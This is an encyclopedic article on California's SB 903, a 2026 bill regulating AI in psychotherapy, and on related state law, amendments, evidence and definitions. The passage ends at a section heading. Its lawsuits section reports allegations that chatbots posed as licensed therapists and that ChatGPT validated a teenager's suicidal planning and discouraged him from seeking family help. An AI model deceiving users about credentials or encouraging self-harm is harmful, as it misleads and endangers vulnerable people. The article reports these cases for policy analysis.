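# California SB 903: Licensed Oversight of AI in Mental Health Care

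## California law on AI and therapy before 2026

California Senate Bill 903 (SB 903) was a 2026 bill to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in psychotherapy. Its short title was the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, and its author, State Senator Steve Padilla, modeled it on a 2025 Illinois statute. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have barred anyone providing therapy from letting an AI system make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, or assess how urgently a person needed care without review and approval by a licensed professional. Therapists would have needed a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. The bill would also have banned companies from advertising therapy delivered by companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a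 user. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### Licensing boards and protected titles

Anyone who wants to practice psychotherapy professionally in California needs a state license or a supervised position on the way to one. The licensing boards are part of the Department of Consumer Affairs, and each board admits, regulates and disciplines the members of one or more professions. According to *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Board of Psychology licenses psychologists, and the Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers, professional clinical counselors and educational psychologists. Psychiatrists are physicians, so they are licensed by the Medical Board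 of California or its osteopathic counterpart. The Board of Registered Nursing licenses psychiatric nurses.

To get a license, an applicant must complete the required education, a period of supervised work if the profession requires it, and an examination. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026) explains that members of the public can then look the person up in BreEZe, the department's online register, and file a complaint there. For a client, a license mostly means that someone has checked the therapist's training and that the license can be taken away.

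California's licensing statutes separately prohibit practicing a profession without a license and using a professional title, or otherwise implying a license, without holding one. The distinction is important for chatbots. The psychology statute prohibits unlicensed people from practicing psychology and from claiming to be psychologists. Similar rules cover the professions under the Board of Behavioral Sciences. For medicine, the offense includes diagnosing or treating a "mental condition" without a license, and the penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both.

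The boards also have quicker tools than prosecution. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) of SB 903 lists fines of up to $5,000 that the board's executive officer can impose by citation for unlicensed practice. A board with probable cause to think that someone is advertising professional services without a license can order that person to stop and to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. The legislature plainly wrote this provision with human practitioners in mind. A separate rule forbids license holders from making false or misleading public statements to attract clients.

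### AB 3030: notices on AI-written messages

Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030), which Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their clinical information. *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (California Legislature, 2024) requires each message to include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human.

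In a letter or an email, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. In video and continuous online exchanges, such as chat-based telehealth, it must stay on display throughout. In an audio message, it must be spoken at the start and again at the end. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters need no disclaimer, because the statute excludes administrative matters from "patient clinical information".

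A large exemption applies when a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the AI's message. The message then needs neither the disclaimer nor the instructions, and the patient does not have to be told that AI wrote it. The statute does not define "read and reviewed", so even a quick glance may qualify.

The definitions also leave out some therapists. A "physician's office" means the office of a physician in solo practice, and a "group practice" needs at least two physicians, so a marriage and family therapist who sees clients alone in a rented room fits neither definition. The enforcement clauses leave out these therapists too, providing for action against licensed facilities, licensed clinics and physicians.

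### AB 489: AI and professional titles

By 2025 chatbots were presenting themselves as doctors and therapists. California had been adding rules on professional titles since 1980, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), but they explicitly covered only individuals or corporations that misrepresented themselves. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extended the rules to AI.

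The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends every existing ban on falsely implying a health care license to people and companies that develop or deploy an AI system, if the system uses a forbidden term in its advertising or "functionality". Including "functionality" covers false claims that a chatbot makes in its own replies, even if the company's marketing makes none. The bill also prohibits AI products from using any term, letter or phrase that implies a licensed human is providing the product's care, advice, reports or assessments.

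Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that introduced itself as a licensed psychologist in a thousand conversations would generate at least a thousand violations. The "appropriate" licensing board enforces the statute and can seek an injunction or restraining order in addition to its existing remedies. The statute creates no right for a deceived user to sue.

In its advisory *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, the California Board of Psychology told its license holders to disclose their use of AI, label AI-generated content, and review, verify and validate any AI material they used. A psychologist who failed to check AI output might face allegations of negligence or of aiding unlicensed practice. AB 489 contains none of those duties; it concerns only misleading terms. The advisory is better read as notice of how the board intends to apply its general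 disciplinary powers, and it covers only the people the board regulates.

### SB 243 and the definition of a companion chatbot

Padilla was also the author of SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. Its definition of "companion chatbot", in section 22601 of the Business and Professions Code, is the one SB 903 later borrowed. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

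- It has a natural language interface, so that a user can talk or type to it in ordinary words.
- It gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs".
- It is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing anthropomorphic features and by being able to keep up a relationship over multiple interactions.

The section then makes three exceptions:

- **Business tools.** A bot falls outside the definition if its only use is customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance.
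- **Video game characters.** The bot must be a feature of the game and its replies must stay on the game. It must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to hold a conversation on other subjects.
- **Voice assistants.** This covers a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice-command interface. The device must not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce output likely to elicit an emotional response.

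Whether a system counts as a companion chatbot depends on what it can do, regardless of what its maker sells it for. A general-purpose assistant may well qualify if it remembers its user and talks like a friend. There is no exception for health products, so a therapy app with free-flowing conversation could also qualify. The maker of a scripted app that offers a menu of prepared answers could fairly argue that the app's responses are not "adaptive".

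SB 243 applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a chatbot platform available to users in California. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly notify users that it is artificial. The operator may not let the chatbot engage with users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online.

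If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, in a continuing conversation, remind them to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. The operator must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From 1 July 2027, operators will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued.

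Unlike AB 489, SB 243 lets individuals sue. A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can seek an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The video game and voice assistant exceptions came late in the negotiations. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that several advocacy groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support shortly before final passage because they thought the bill had become too weak. The week he signed the bill, Newsom vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064, which would have denied children access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He wrote that its restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors.

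### The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act

California's main medical privacy statute, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, is older than these laws and is not specific to AI. It prohibits health care providers, health plans and their contractors from sharing, selling or otherwise using a patient's medical information for purposes unnecessary to that patient's care, unless the patient authorizes it or the law makes an exception.

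Psychotherapy records get additional protection. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), even someone legally entitled to outpatient therapy records must normally first send a signed request to both the provider and the patient. The request must state what information the person wants, the limits on its use, how long they will keep it, and that they will destroy it afterward. A breach that causes a patient economic loss or personal injury can be a misdemeanor. Providers that handle medical records negligently face civil damages or an administrative fine, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2089 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

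That last analysis concerned the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2089* (2022), which brought mental health apps under the Act. The bill covers an app or website that collects information about a consumer's diagnosed or inferred mental health or substance use disorder, markets itself as facilitating mental health services, and uses the information to facilitate those services. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979, a broader health care AI bill from the same year, reprints this definition. A business that offers such an app or website for managing health information, or for diagnosis or treatment, owes its users the same confidentiality that a clinic owes its patients.

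The Act treats the business as a "provider of health care", but expressly not for the purposes of any other law. An app can therefore have a therapist's duty of confidentiality without needing a therapist's license. The marketing condition also means that a company can stay outside this category by selling its chatbot as a friend.

### How a California bill becomes law

A California bill begins in either the Senate ("SB") or the Assembly ("AB"). Committees hear the bill and can amend it, and each amendment produces a new dated text. SB 903 was amended four times between April and August 2026. If the second house changes a bill, the first must vote to accept the changes, which is called concurrence. The final version, called the enrolled text, goes to the governor. If the governor signs the bill, the Secretary of State files it as a numbered chapter of that year's statutes. If the governor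 vetoes it, the bill returns to the house where it began, and only a two-thirds vote in each house can override the veto.

SB 243 moved through the final stages of the legislative process at the usual pace. The Assembly passed it on 10 September 2025, and the Senate concurred the next day. According to GovBuddy, it reached Newsom on 22 September. He signed it three weeks later as Chapter 677.

### Therapy without a claim to a license

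An app that calls itself a coach or a companion can spend an hour every night working through a user's depression without using any word that AB 489 forbids. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development said Wysa and Woebot made no medical claims but offered users techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, an established treatment for depression and anxiety. Replika, an AI companion, offered emotional support but did not claim to address mental health. SB 243 would require notices and a suicide protocol from such a product if it met the definition of a companion chatbot, but it has no rule about whether the product may act as a therapist.

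People disagreed about whether California law already prohibited AI from delivering psychotherapy. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association told legislators that licensing law did. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) gives their position some support, stating that only a licensed natural person may practice medicine and that AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. But staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee reported concerns that many mental health chatbots were operating in a "legal gray area", even after AB 489.

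The associations probably had the stronger argument under the law as written. In practice, a board would first have to establish that it had jurisdiction, then show that a particular conversation was treatment and not just sympathetic talk. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences raised the question of jurisdiction about SB 903, which, like AB 489, referred to the "appropriate" licensing board. If a chatbot never names the profession it is imitating, the case might belong to any of four boards.

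### Therapists' own use of AI

Licensed therapists were also using AI. In an American Psychiatric Association survey cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, more than a quarter of psychiatrists used it to help with clinical notes. The state's medical practice law allows physicians to use such tools as long as the care meets the ordinary professional standard, and it does not itself require them to tell patients. Privacy laws may also apply when a physician records a session. AB 3030 covers what AI writes to patients, so it does not apply to progress notes, transcripts or suggested diagnoses that only the therapist sees.

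The California Board of Behavioral Sciences received a few complaints about AI in therapy in the year before its 2026 analysis. One therapist had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, the kind of lapse confidentiality law is meant to address. Another had used AI to write therapy notes although the client had declined to consent, and a third had used it to guide the conversation during a session. None of the four statutes specifically addressed either of the last two situations.

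## January to June 2026: the first drafts and the case for the bill

Padilla introduced SB 903 on 21 January 2026. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's press release that day, *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products* (2026), listed three sponsors, which in California are outside organizations that propose a bill or campaign for it. They were the state's professional associations for psychologists and for marriage and family therapists, and the California Behavioral Health Association, which represents providers. The National Union of Healthcare Workers had joined them by 13 April, when the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development held the bill's first hearing.

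### The Illinois statute

Padilla took the bill's short title and much of its wording from Illinois Public Act 104-0054, which became law in August 2025. Under the Illinois act, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work such as billing and for supplementary work such as keeping records, if they take full responsibility for the results. Before using AI in this way with a recorded or transcribed session, they must tell the client in writing and get consent.

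The act also says that a professional may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The state's professional regulator can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

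*Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104-0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025) describes the act as the first state statute to explicitly define and regulate AI in psychotherapy, according to the abstract quoted in the Medical Board of California's analysis of SB 903. Szoke and colleagues found it unclear whether "therapeutic communication" included AI-written session summaries, psychoeducation (teaching clients about a condition and its treatment) or software that flags at-risk clients. Illinois allows AI to assist only with tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, so therapists need to know whether session summaries count before using software to write them. The paper proposes judging each tool by its evidence, safety, fidelity and legal compliance.

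### The January draft

The first version of SB 903, available on the CalMatters Digital Democracy website, closely followed Illinois's law. It would have prohibited any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to Californians, "including through the use of internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducted it. The bill defined therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a mental health or substance use condition. An app that guided users through exercises for depression could have broken this rule even if it never claimed a license. AB 489 does not prohibit such an app. The app's maker might still have invoked an exemption for public self-help materials that did not purport to offer therapy.

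Licensed professionals would have faced the same four restrictions as in Illinois, with one exception. They could have let an AI product communicate therapeutically with clients if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it and it complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. AI could have written a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviewed and approved it, and the draft prohibited using AI to detect emotions outright.

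The term "therapeutic communication" was very broad. In a clinical or professional setting, it included offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, so it might have covered a clinic's booking chatbot that expressed sympathy to an anxious caller.

A therapist would have needed a client's written consent to use AI for supplementary work involving a recorded or transcribed session. The client would first have had to receive written notice of the tool's specific purpose.

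The Department of Consumer Affairs would have investigated violations and imposed civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Anyone accused could have requested a hearing before being penalized. One agency could therefore have fined both therapists and technology companies, including companies with no license to revoke.

### The sponsors' case

Senator Steve Padilla's argument began with the shortage of therapists. According to his office, nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and a growing number of people were turning to chatbots. The Senate business committee cited an American Psychological Association figure that 60% of psychologists could not accept new patients. Padilla's office said companies were responding to the demand with "AI Therapists" and named Therabot, Wysa, TherapyAI, TherapistGPT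 and Abby.

A shortage of therapists could also be a reason to allow more AI therapy. The psychologists' and family therapists' associations sponsoring the bill answered that AI cannot hold legal or ethical responsibility for care as a clinician does. They also told the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee that AI cannot reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians notice. Padilla went further, saying that therapy works because of human qualities that AI cannot replicate, such as empathy, lived experience and trust.

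The accountability argument is stronger because it does not depend on how well chatbots perform. A licensing board can discipline a negligent therapist even if a chatbot would have given the same bad advice. Padilla's claim about empathy is partly a prediction about what software can do, so trials can provide evidence against it.

Padilla's fact sheet also listed concerns "according to clinicians" about privacy, over-reliance, wrong treatment recommendations and chatbots' limited understanding of a client's background. These came from *Balancing risks and benefits* (2025), a paper by Hipgrave and colleagues on clinicians' perspectives on generative AI chatbots. The Senate privacy committee quoted the same paper at greater length. The paper's literature review also listed possible benefits, including lower cost, availability at any hour, support in several languages and less stigma about seeking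 help.

The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association wanted the bill amended. They wrote that it did not distinguish clearly between administrative tools, clinical decision support and autonomous systems, so clinicians might avoid useful software for fear of breaking the law. They also argued that licensing law already ruled out AI psychotherapy. That argument had some support from Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had advised in January 2025 that California law "does not allow delegation of the practice of medicine to AI", according to an Assembly analysis published by CalMatters.

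### The April amendments

Padilla rewrote the bill on 7 April, before its first hearing. The new version kept the ban on offering therapy without a licensed professional but dropped the department's power to investigate and fine. Enforcement moved to the "appropriate" licensing board or enforcement agency, which could seek an injunction or use its existing remedies. This changed little for therapists, whose boards could already discipline them, but for unlicensed companies it removed the only fine written into the bill.

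The bill became broader in other respects. Its restrictions on AI had applied only to licensed professionals, but they now covered any person or company that provided psychotherapy or conducted triage or screening. Padilla also added a ban on using AI to assess how urgently someone needed psychotherapy, or what kind or level they needed, even if a professional reviewed the assessment. The bill had already required review and approval of AI-generated treatment plans, and it now required the same for diagnoses and assessment results.

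The April text divided responsibility between therapists and their employers. Therapists who chose their own AI tools had to make sure the tools complied with the bill. If an employer required or authorized a tool, the employer had to deploy it lawfully and direct staff to use it lawfully. The therapist was still responsible for using it in a clinically appropriate way.

Some of the amendments made AI easier to use. Clients could consent verbally if someone documented it in the record, and they would keep their rights to care if they refused. The list of permitted supplementary support now explicitly included progress notes and AI documentation tools, which largely settled the question about session summaries that Szoke and colleagues had raised in Illinois.

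The condition for AI to communicate with clients also became much looser. A product no longer needed FDA approval if it was consistent with FDA guidance on "low-risk general wellness products" or clinical support software. That guidance mostly describes software the FDA does not intend to review, so a company could have met the condition without any regulator examining its chatbot.

Two of the April changes were poorly drafted. One prohibited companies from sharing, selling or storing "any data obtained from psychotherapy", or training AI models on it. Read literally, it would have stopped a medical records company from storing a therapist's notes.

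The other replaced the bill's own list of licensed professionals with the definition of "psychotherapist" in section 1010 of the Evidence Code, which helps determine whose conversations with patients are privileged in court. The Medical Board of California pointed out that this definition includes doctors from "any state or nation" whom a patient reasonably believes to spend much of their time on psychiatry. Including them makes sense for protecting the secrets of patients who misjudged a doctor's specialty, but less sense for deciding who may approve an AI's diagnosis.

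### The lawsuits and Maria Raine's testimony

The most disturbing evidence before legislators came from parents' lawsuits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described three, relying on allegations for its account of what the chatbots did.

Two of the lawsuits concerned Character.AI, a service on which users chat with AI-generated characters. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after using a chatbot intensely for months. His mother said the chatbot had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The other case involved an autistic boy in Texas, whom court documents call J.F. His parents alleged that he became violent toward them and lost 20 pounds while using the service. A chatbot playing a psychologist allegedly told him it was as if his whole childhood had been "robbed" from him.

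The third lawsuit was against OpenAI. ChatGPT allegedly validated the suicidal thoughts of 16-year-old Adam Raine over several months, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods before his death. OpenAI has denied liability.

Adam's mother, Maria Raine, testified for the bill at the Senate privacy committee's hearing on 20 April. Padilla introduced her as a licensed clinical social worker, according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters. Citizen Portal's *Sen. Padilla's bill would require a licensed clinician in the loop* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, reports that Raine said Adam had started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for ordinary teenage purposes and that it later validated and escalated his suicidal planning.

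These cases supported different parts of the bill. Setzer and J.F. had allegedly used chatbots that posed as mental health professionals, and AB 489 had since prohibited AI products from falsely implying a license. ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant, and the account of Adam's death does not depend on ChatGPT claiming to be a therapist. A ban on offering therapy without a professional would have applied only if his conversations counted as therapy. SB 243's suicide protocol addresses the risk of suicide more directly, if ChatGPT meets the definition of a companion chatbot.

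In December 2024 the American Psychological Association had urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists, arguing that bans on false professional titles should apply to software too. In September 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into how companies measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots, especially on children.

No senator voted against the bill. The business committee approved it 11–0 and the privacy committee 8–0, and the full Senate passed it 39–0 on 19 May.

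### The June amendments

On 8 June, after the bill had reached the Assembly, Padilla removed its central prohibition, which would have barred companies from providing psychotherapy without a licensed professional. The replacement prohibited them from advertising or "otherwise purport[ing] to offer" psychotherapy services delivered through companion chatbots, including by claiming that a chatbot was a therapist. The clause written for therapy companies now depended on what a company claimed to offer, but the bill kept its restrictions on AI in psychotherapy, triage and screening.

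The Senate had therefore passed a broader ban than the one the Assembly considered. The change partly addressed the medical and hospital associations' complaint that the original ban duplicated licensing law. The sponsors' letter in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 1 July still gave an outdated description of the bill, saying that it prohibited anyone from providing psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it.

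Padilla also narrowed the definitions. Communication now counted as psychotherapeutic only if its purpose was to diagnose or treat a disorder or concern. He removed emotional support, reassurance, empathy and behavioral feedback from the list of examples. He also excluded general wellness education, which partly resolved the Illinois question about psychoeducation. The exclusion would have covered a lesson on sleep, but perhaps not one on managing a particular client's panic disorder.

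Several of these changes matched requests from doctors. At the hearing on 13 April, Karthik Sarma of the California Medical Association recommended clarifying psychotherapeutic communication and protecting research and FDA-approved products, according to Citizen Portal. The June text exempted research by academic and nonprofit institutions that followed the usual ethics and privacy rules. It also restored the requirement that an AI product have FDA approval before communicating therapeutically with clients.

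At the same time, Padilla added an exemption from the whole bill for any tool that the FDA had cleared, authorized or approved, as long as people used it for its approved purpose. The Assembly privacy committee's staff pointed out that this exemption "swallows" the narrower rule. A chatbot with FDA approval would not have had to meet the narrower rule's HIPAA condition. The 2 July amendments deleted the general exemption.

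The June version replaced the Evidence Code reference with a list of 17 categories of professionals. Doctors now had to be authorized to practice in California, although the patient's reasonable belief about their specialty still counted. The January draft had named registered and certified drug counselors, but the June list had no separate entry for them.

The ban on using therapy data now applied only to uses "inconsistent with any applicable law". This let companies store records again, but the ban no longer prohibited anything that was otherwise legal. Padilla also deleted the word "anonymized" from the clause on using AI to track clients' progress, which was sensible because therapists need to know which client the data describes.

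The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions approved this version 17–0 on 16 June. The bill still prohibited AI from assessing how urgently someone needed psychotherapy, even if a professional reviewed the result. The July amendments instead allowed all the restricted uses with review and approval.

### Clinical evidence on therapy chatbots

The bill's supporters and opponents were often talking about different kinds of software. Older therapy chatbots chose from replies that people had written in advance. Generative chatbots compose new ones, which makes them better at conversation but harder to test, because the same message can produce a different answer each time.

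The best-known early trial involved Woebot, a scripted chatbot. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 students to use Woebot or read an electronic book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell significantly in the Woebot group but not in the other. The Assembly privacy committee wrote in its analysis that Woebot users also had significantly lower anxiety, but anxiety fell in both groups, so the trial isn't good evidence that Woebot reduced it. The trial was also small and short, and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. In 2025, the company shut down its consumer app, which had served about 1.5 million people. The committee attributed the closure to difficulties with FDA authorization and competition from products like ChatGPT.

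The stronger evidence for generative chatbots is a 2025 trial of Therabot, a product on Padilla's list that Dartmouth College researchers had developed. Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some received Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. The Therabot users improved more on all three kinds of symptoms, and their depression symptoms fell by about half on average. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are not being treated. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that software cannot help people with depression.

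Safety studies give more cause for concern. The Senate privacy committee cited 2025 research from Stanford University, which found that therapy chatbots could contribute to "harmful stigma and dangerous responses". The researchers asked chatbots about fictional people with various conditions and found more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression. They also wrote messages that hinted at suicidal intent, and some chatbots missed the hint and answered the literal question. Such a failure could be fatal, though a test like this cannot measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

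Other claims in the legislative analyses rest on weaker evidence. The Assembly privacy committee reported that therapy chatbots have about half the effect of traditional cognitive behavioral therapy. Its source was a post on the blog Build MVP Fast, so the figure deserves little weight. The committee also reported that people who used Wysa's AI tools between therapy sessions were three times more likely to complete the sessions. That finding came from an evaluation of a service for health care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers who chose to use the tools may have been more motivated to begin with.

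The Senate business committee cited a 2014 study in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose personal information than people who believed a human was operating it. This may explain some of chatbots' appeal, but it is not evidence about treatment.

In a survey that NBC New York reported in February 2026, more than 90% of the psychiatrists and counselors who responded feared that companion chatbots would increase problems such as social withdrawal and, among people in crisis, delusions or self-harm. Half of the psychiatrists and over 70% of the counselors worried that AI in their field would make overall mental health worse. Their experience gives these fears some weight, but they are predictions from people with a professional interest in the issue.

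The evidence suggests that some adults with depression or anxiety can benefit from a well-designed chatbot, at least for a few weeks. Supervision matters most for minors and people in crisis because they are at greatest risk if a chatbot misses a warning sign or encourages a dangerous idea.

### Evidence on review by a professional

Much of SB 903 concerned clinics and therapists who use AI while a licensed professional checks its work. None of the studies the committees cited compared AI recommendations reviewed by a clinician with unreviewed ones. The lawsuits provided no evidence about the effect of such review either, because no professional was overseeing the conversations involved.

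The Therabot trial comes closest. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or the chatbot gave an inappropriate reply. But they read the messages after Therabot had sent them, and every user had the same monitoring, so the trial cannot show how much the staff contributed. Approving each message in advance would also be very different. A therapist can reasonably check a treatment plan before using it, but checking every chat message would noticeably delay replies, including to people writing at 2 a.m.

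In the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* (2026), Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a member of the healthcare workers' union and a therapist at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, said that AI was already "recommending the wrong type of treatment for our patients". She gave no numbers, but her account suggests how review might help, since a therapist who knows the patient may recognize a bad recommendation.

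Therapists might not catch such errors reliably. The same press release cited an American Psychiatric Association survey in which 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI. Padilla's office presented this as a reason for the bill, but the bill would have had those same professionals review the AI's work.

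## The final text: who and what it covered, and what it exempted

The enrolled text that GovBuddy reproduces would have added sections 4989.80 to 4989.87 to the Business and Professions Code. Under section 4989.81, their purpose is to ensure that licensed professionals deliver psychotherapy and to protect the public from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The section also mentions respect for individual choice and for community and faith-based support, as well as AI's potential to expand clinical capacity.

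A purpose section imposes no duties, though courts can consult it when other wording is unclear. In June, Padilla removed the January draft's general ban on offering psychotherapy without a licensed professional, but the final bill's purpose section still reads as if the ban were there. The bill's scope depended instead on the definitions in section 4989.82, the exemptions in section 4989.87 and one sentence in section 4989.83 about the permitted uses of AI.

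### Who had to comply

Most of the bill's rules applied to "an individual, corporation, or entity". Section 4989.83(a), which limited the uses of AI, covered any of these that "provides or facilitates psychotherapy services". It set no minimum size, so it would have covered both a hospital chain and a marriage and family therapist in a rented room, whom AB 3030 leaves out. It would also have covered businesses without a license.

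The bill did not define "facilitates". The clearest case is an online platform that matches clients with therapists and hosts their video sessions. A company that sells scheduling software to clinics also facilitates psychotherapy in the ordinary sense of the word, but this would have made little difference, because the bill allowed AI to schedule appointments. An insurer that used AI to decide how many sessions a patient needed would have faced more legal risk.

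The ban on AI recording without consent and the ban on advertising chatbots as therapy applied to any individual, corporation or entity, whether or not it provided psychotherapy.

### The 18 categories of licensed professional

Only a licensed professional could give the review and approval that the bill required for certain uses of AI. The January draft had ended its list of these professionals with a catch-all for anyone else whom the state authorized to provide therapy. The final list was closed. Its 18 categories fall into six groups:

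| Group | Number of categories | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed therapists and psychiatrists | 6 | Psychologists; marriage and family therapists; professional clinical counselors; educational psychologists; clinical social workers, when doing nonmedical psychotherapy; California doctors who devote a substantial part of their time to psychiatry, or whose patient reasonably believes that they do |
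| School psychologists | 1 | Holders of a state credential for that work |
| Psychiatric nurses | 3 | Registered nurses with a master's degree in the specialty and a place on the nursing board's list; clinical nurse specialists; nationally certified nurse practitioners |
| Registered associates under supervision | 3 | Psychological associates and associate marriage and family therapists, who share a category; associate clinical social workers; associate professional clinical counselors |
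| Trainees and interns | 4 | Psychological trainees; marriage and family therapist trainees; clinical counselor trainees; social work interns |
| People who treat minors under section 6924 of the Family Code | 1 | Those whom that section authorizes to treat or counsel minors who consent to their own care |

Educational psychologists and social work interns were added to the list in June, after the California Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out that the Evidence Code definition in the April text omitted them. Nurse practitioners were added in July.

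The term "licensed professional" is misleading, because seven of the categories cover people still working toward a license. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis, published by CalMatters, noted that the definition included "various unlicensed trainees". A student on a clinical placement could therefore have approved an AI-written diagnosis. Most of the entries for associates and trainees require supervision, and several list the professions that may supervise. The entry for social work interns contains only the words "A social work intern" and sets no conditions.

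There is a reasonable case for including trainees. They already assess and treat clients under supervision, and it would be odd to trust them to write a diagnosis but not to check one. But trainees have the least experience, so they are more likely to miss a diagnosis that is plausible but wrong.

### The main definitions

The bill used California's general statutory definition of AI. It covers any engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. This definition is much broader than the generative AI that AB 3030 regulates, and includes software that transcribes speech or predicts which clients will stop attending. A spreadsheet that adds up questionnaire answers probably falls outside the definition because it applies a fixed rule and infers nothing. A chatbot that only offers menus of prepared replies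 probably does too, but many scripted products use AI to interpret what a user types.

"Psychotherapy services" meant services to diagnose or treat a person's mental health or substance use disorder. Earlier drafts had also covered services to "improve" a condition, but Padilla removed that word in June and changed "condition" to "disorder". Helping someone through ordinary grief or a stressful job would no longer have counted unless the person had a disorder.

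The definition was broad in another respect, because it did not limit psychotherapy to talking. A family doctor who diagnoses depression and prescribes an antidepressant provides a service to diagnose and treat a mental health disorder. Yet most family doctors would not have been licensed professionals under the bill, because they do not spend a substantial part of their time on psychiatry. The bill allowed AI to write notes only to assist a licensed professional. Read literally, it would have stopped these doctors from using an AI note-taker during an appointment about depression, even with the patient's consent.

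Drug treatment clinics would have had a similar problem. Treating a substance use disorder counted as psychotherapy, but the certified counselors who do much of that work were not listed separately. A board or court might have avoided these results by giving "psychotherapy" its everyday meaning, though little in the definition supported that reading.

"Psychotherapeutic communication" had two main conditions. The interaction, which could be verbal, nonverbal or written, had to take place "in a clinical or professional setting", and its purpose had to be to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder "or concern". The bill gave three examples:

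- direct interactions with clients for that purpose;
- guidance, therapeutic strategies or interventions designed to achieve mental health outcomes;
- working with clients to develop or change their therapeutic goals or treatment plans.

Because the definition included mental health concerns as well as disorders, it covered some conversations that "psychotherapy services" did not. A couple who see a therapist about their constant arguments may have a mental health concern even if neither has a disorder. Their sessions could then have been psychotherapeutic communication without being psychotherapy services, and the therapist would have needed consent to record them with AI.

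The exclusion for general wellness education, which Padilla added in June, did not cover advice meant to treat a specific disorder or concern. A clinic could have let AI send all its patients a reminder to exercise. The exclusion would not have covered a message telling a depressed patient to take a walk every morning, because planned activity is an established treatment for depression. The same message might be excluded or not, depending on who received it and why.

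"Triage or screening" meant assessing someone's health concerns and symptoms to determine how urgently they needed psychotherapy, the clinical nature of that need, or the appropriate level of care. An intake chatbot would meet this definition if it asked a caller about sleep, drinking and suicidal thoughts, then sent the caller to either a crisis counselor or a waiting list. The person did not have to be a client already. The definition also did not mention a clinical or professional setting, which matters for general-purpose chatbots.

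### What AI could do as support

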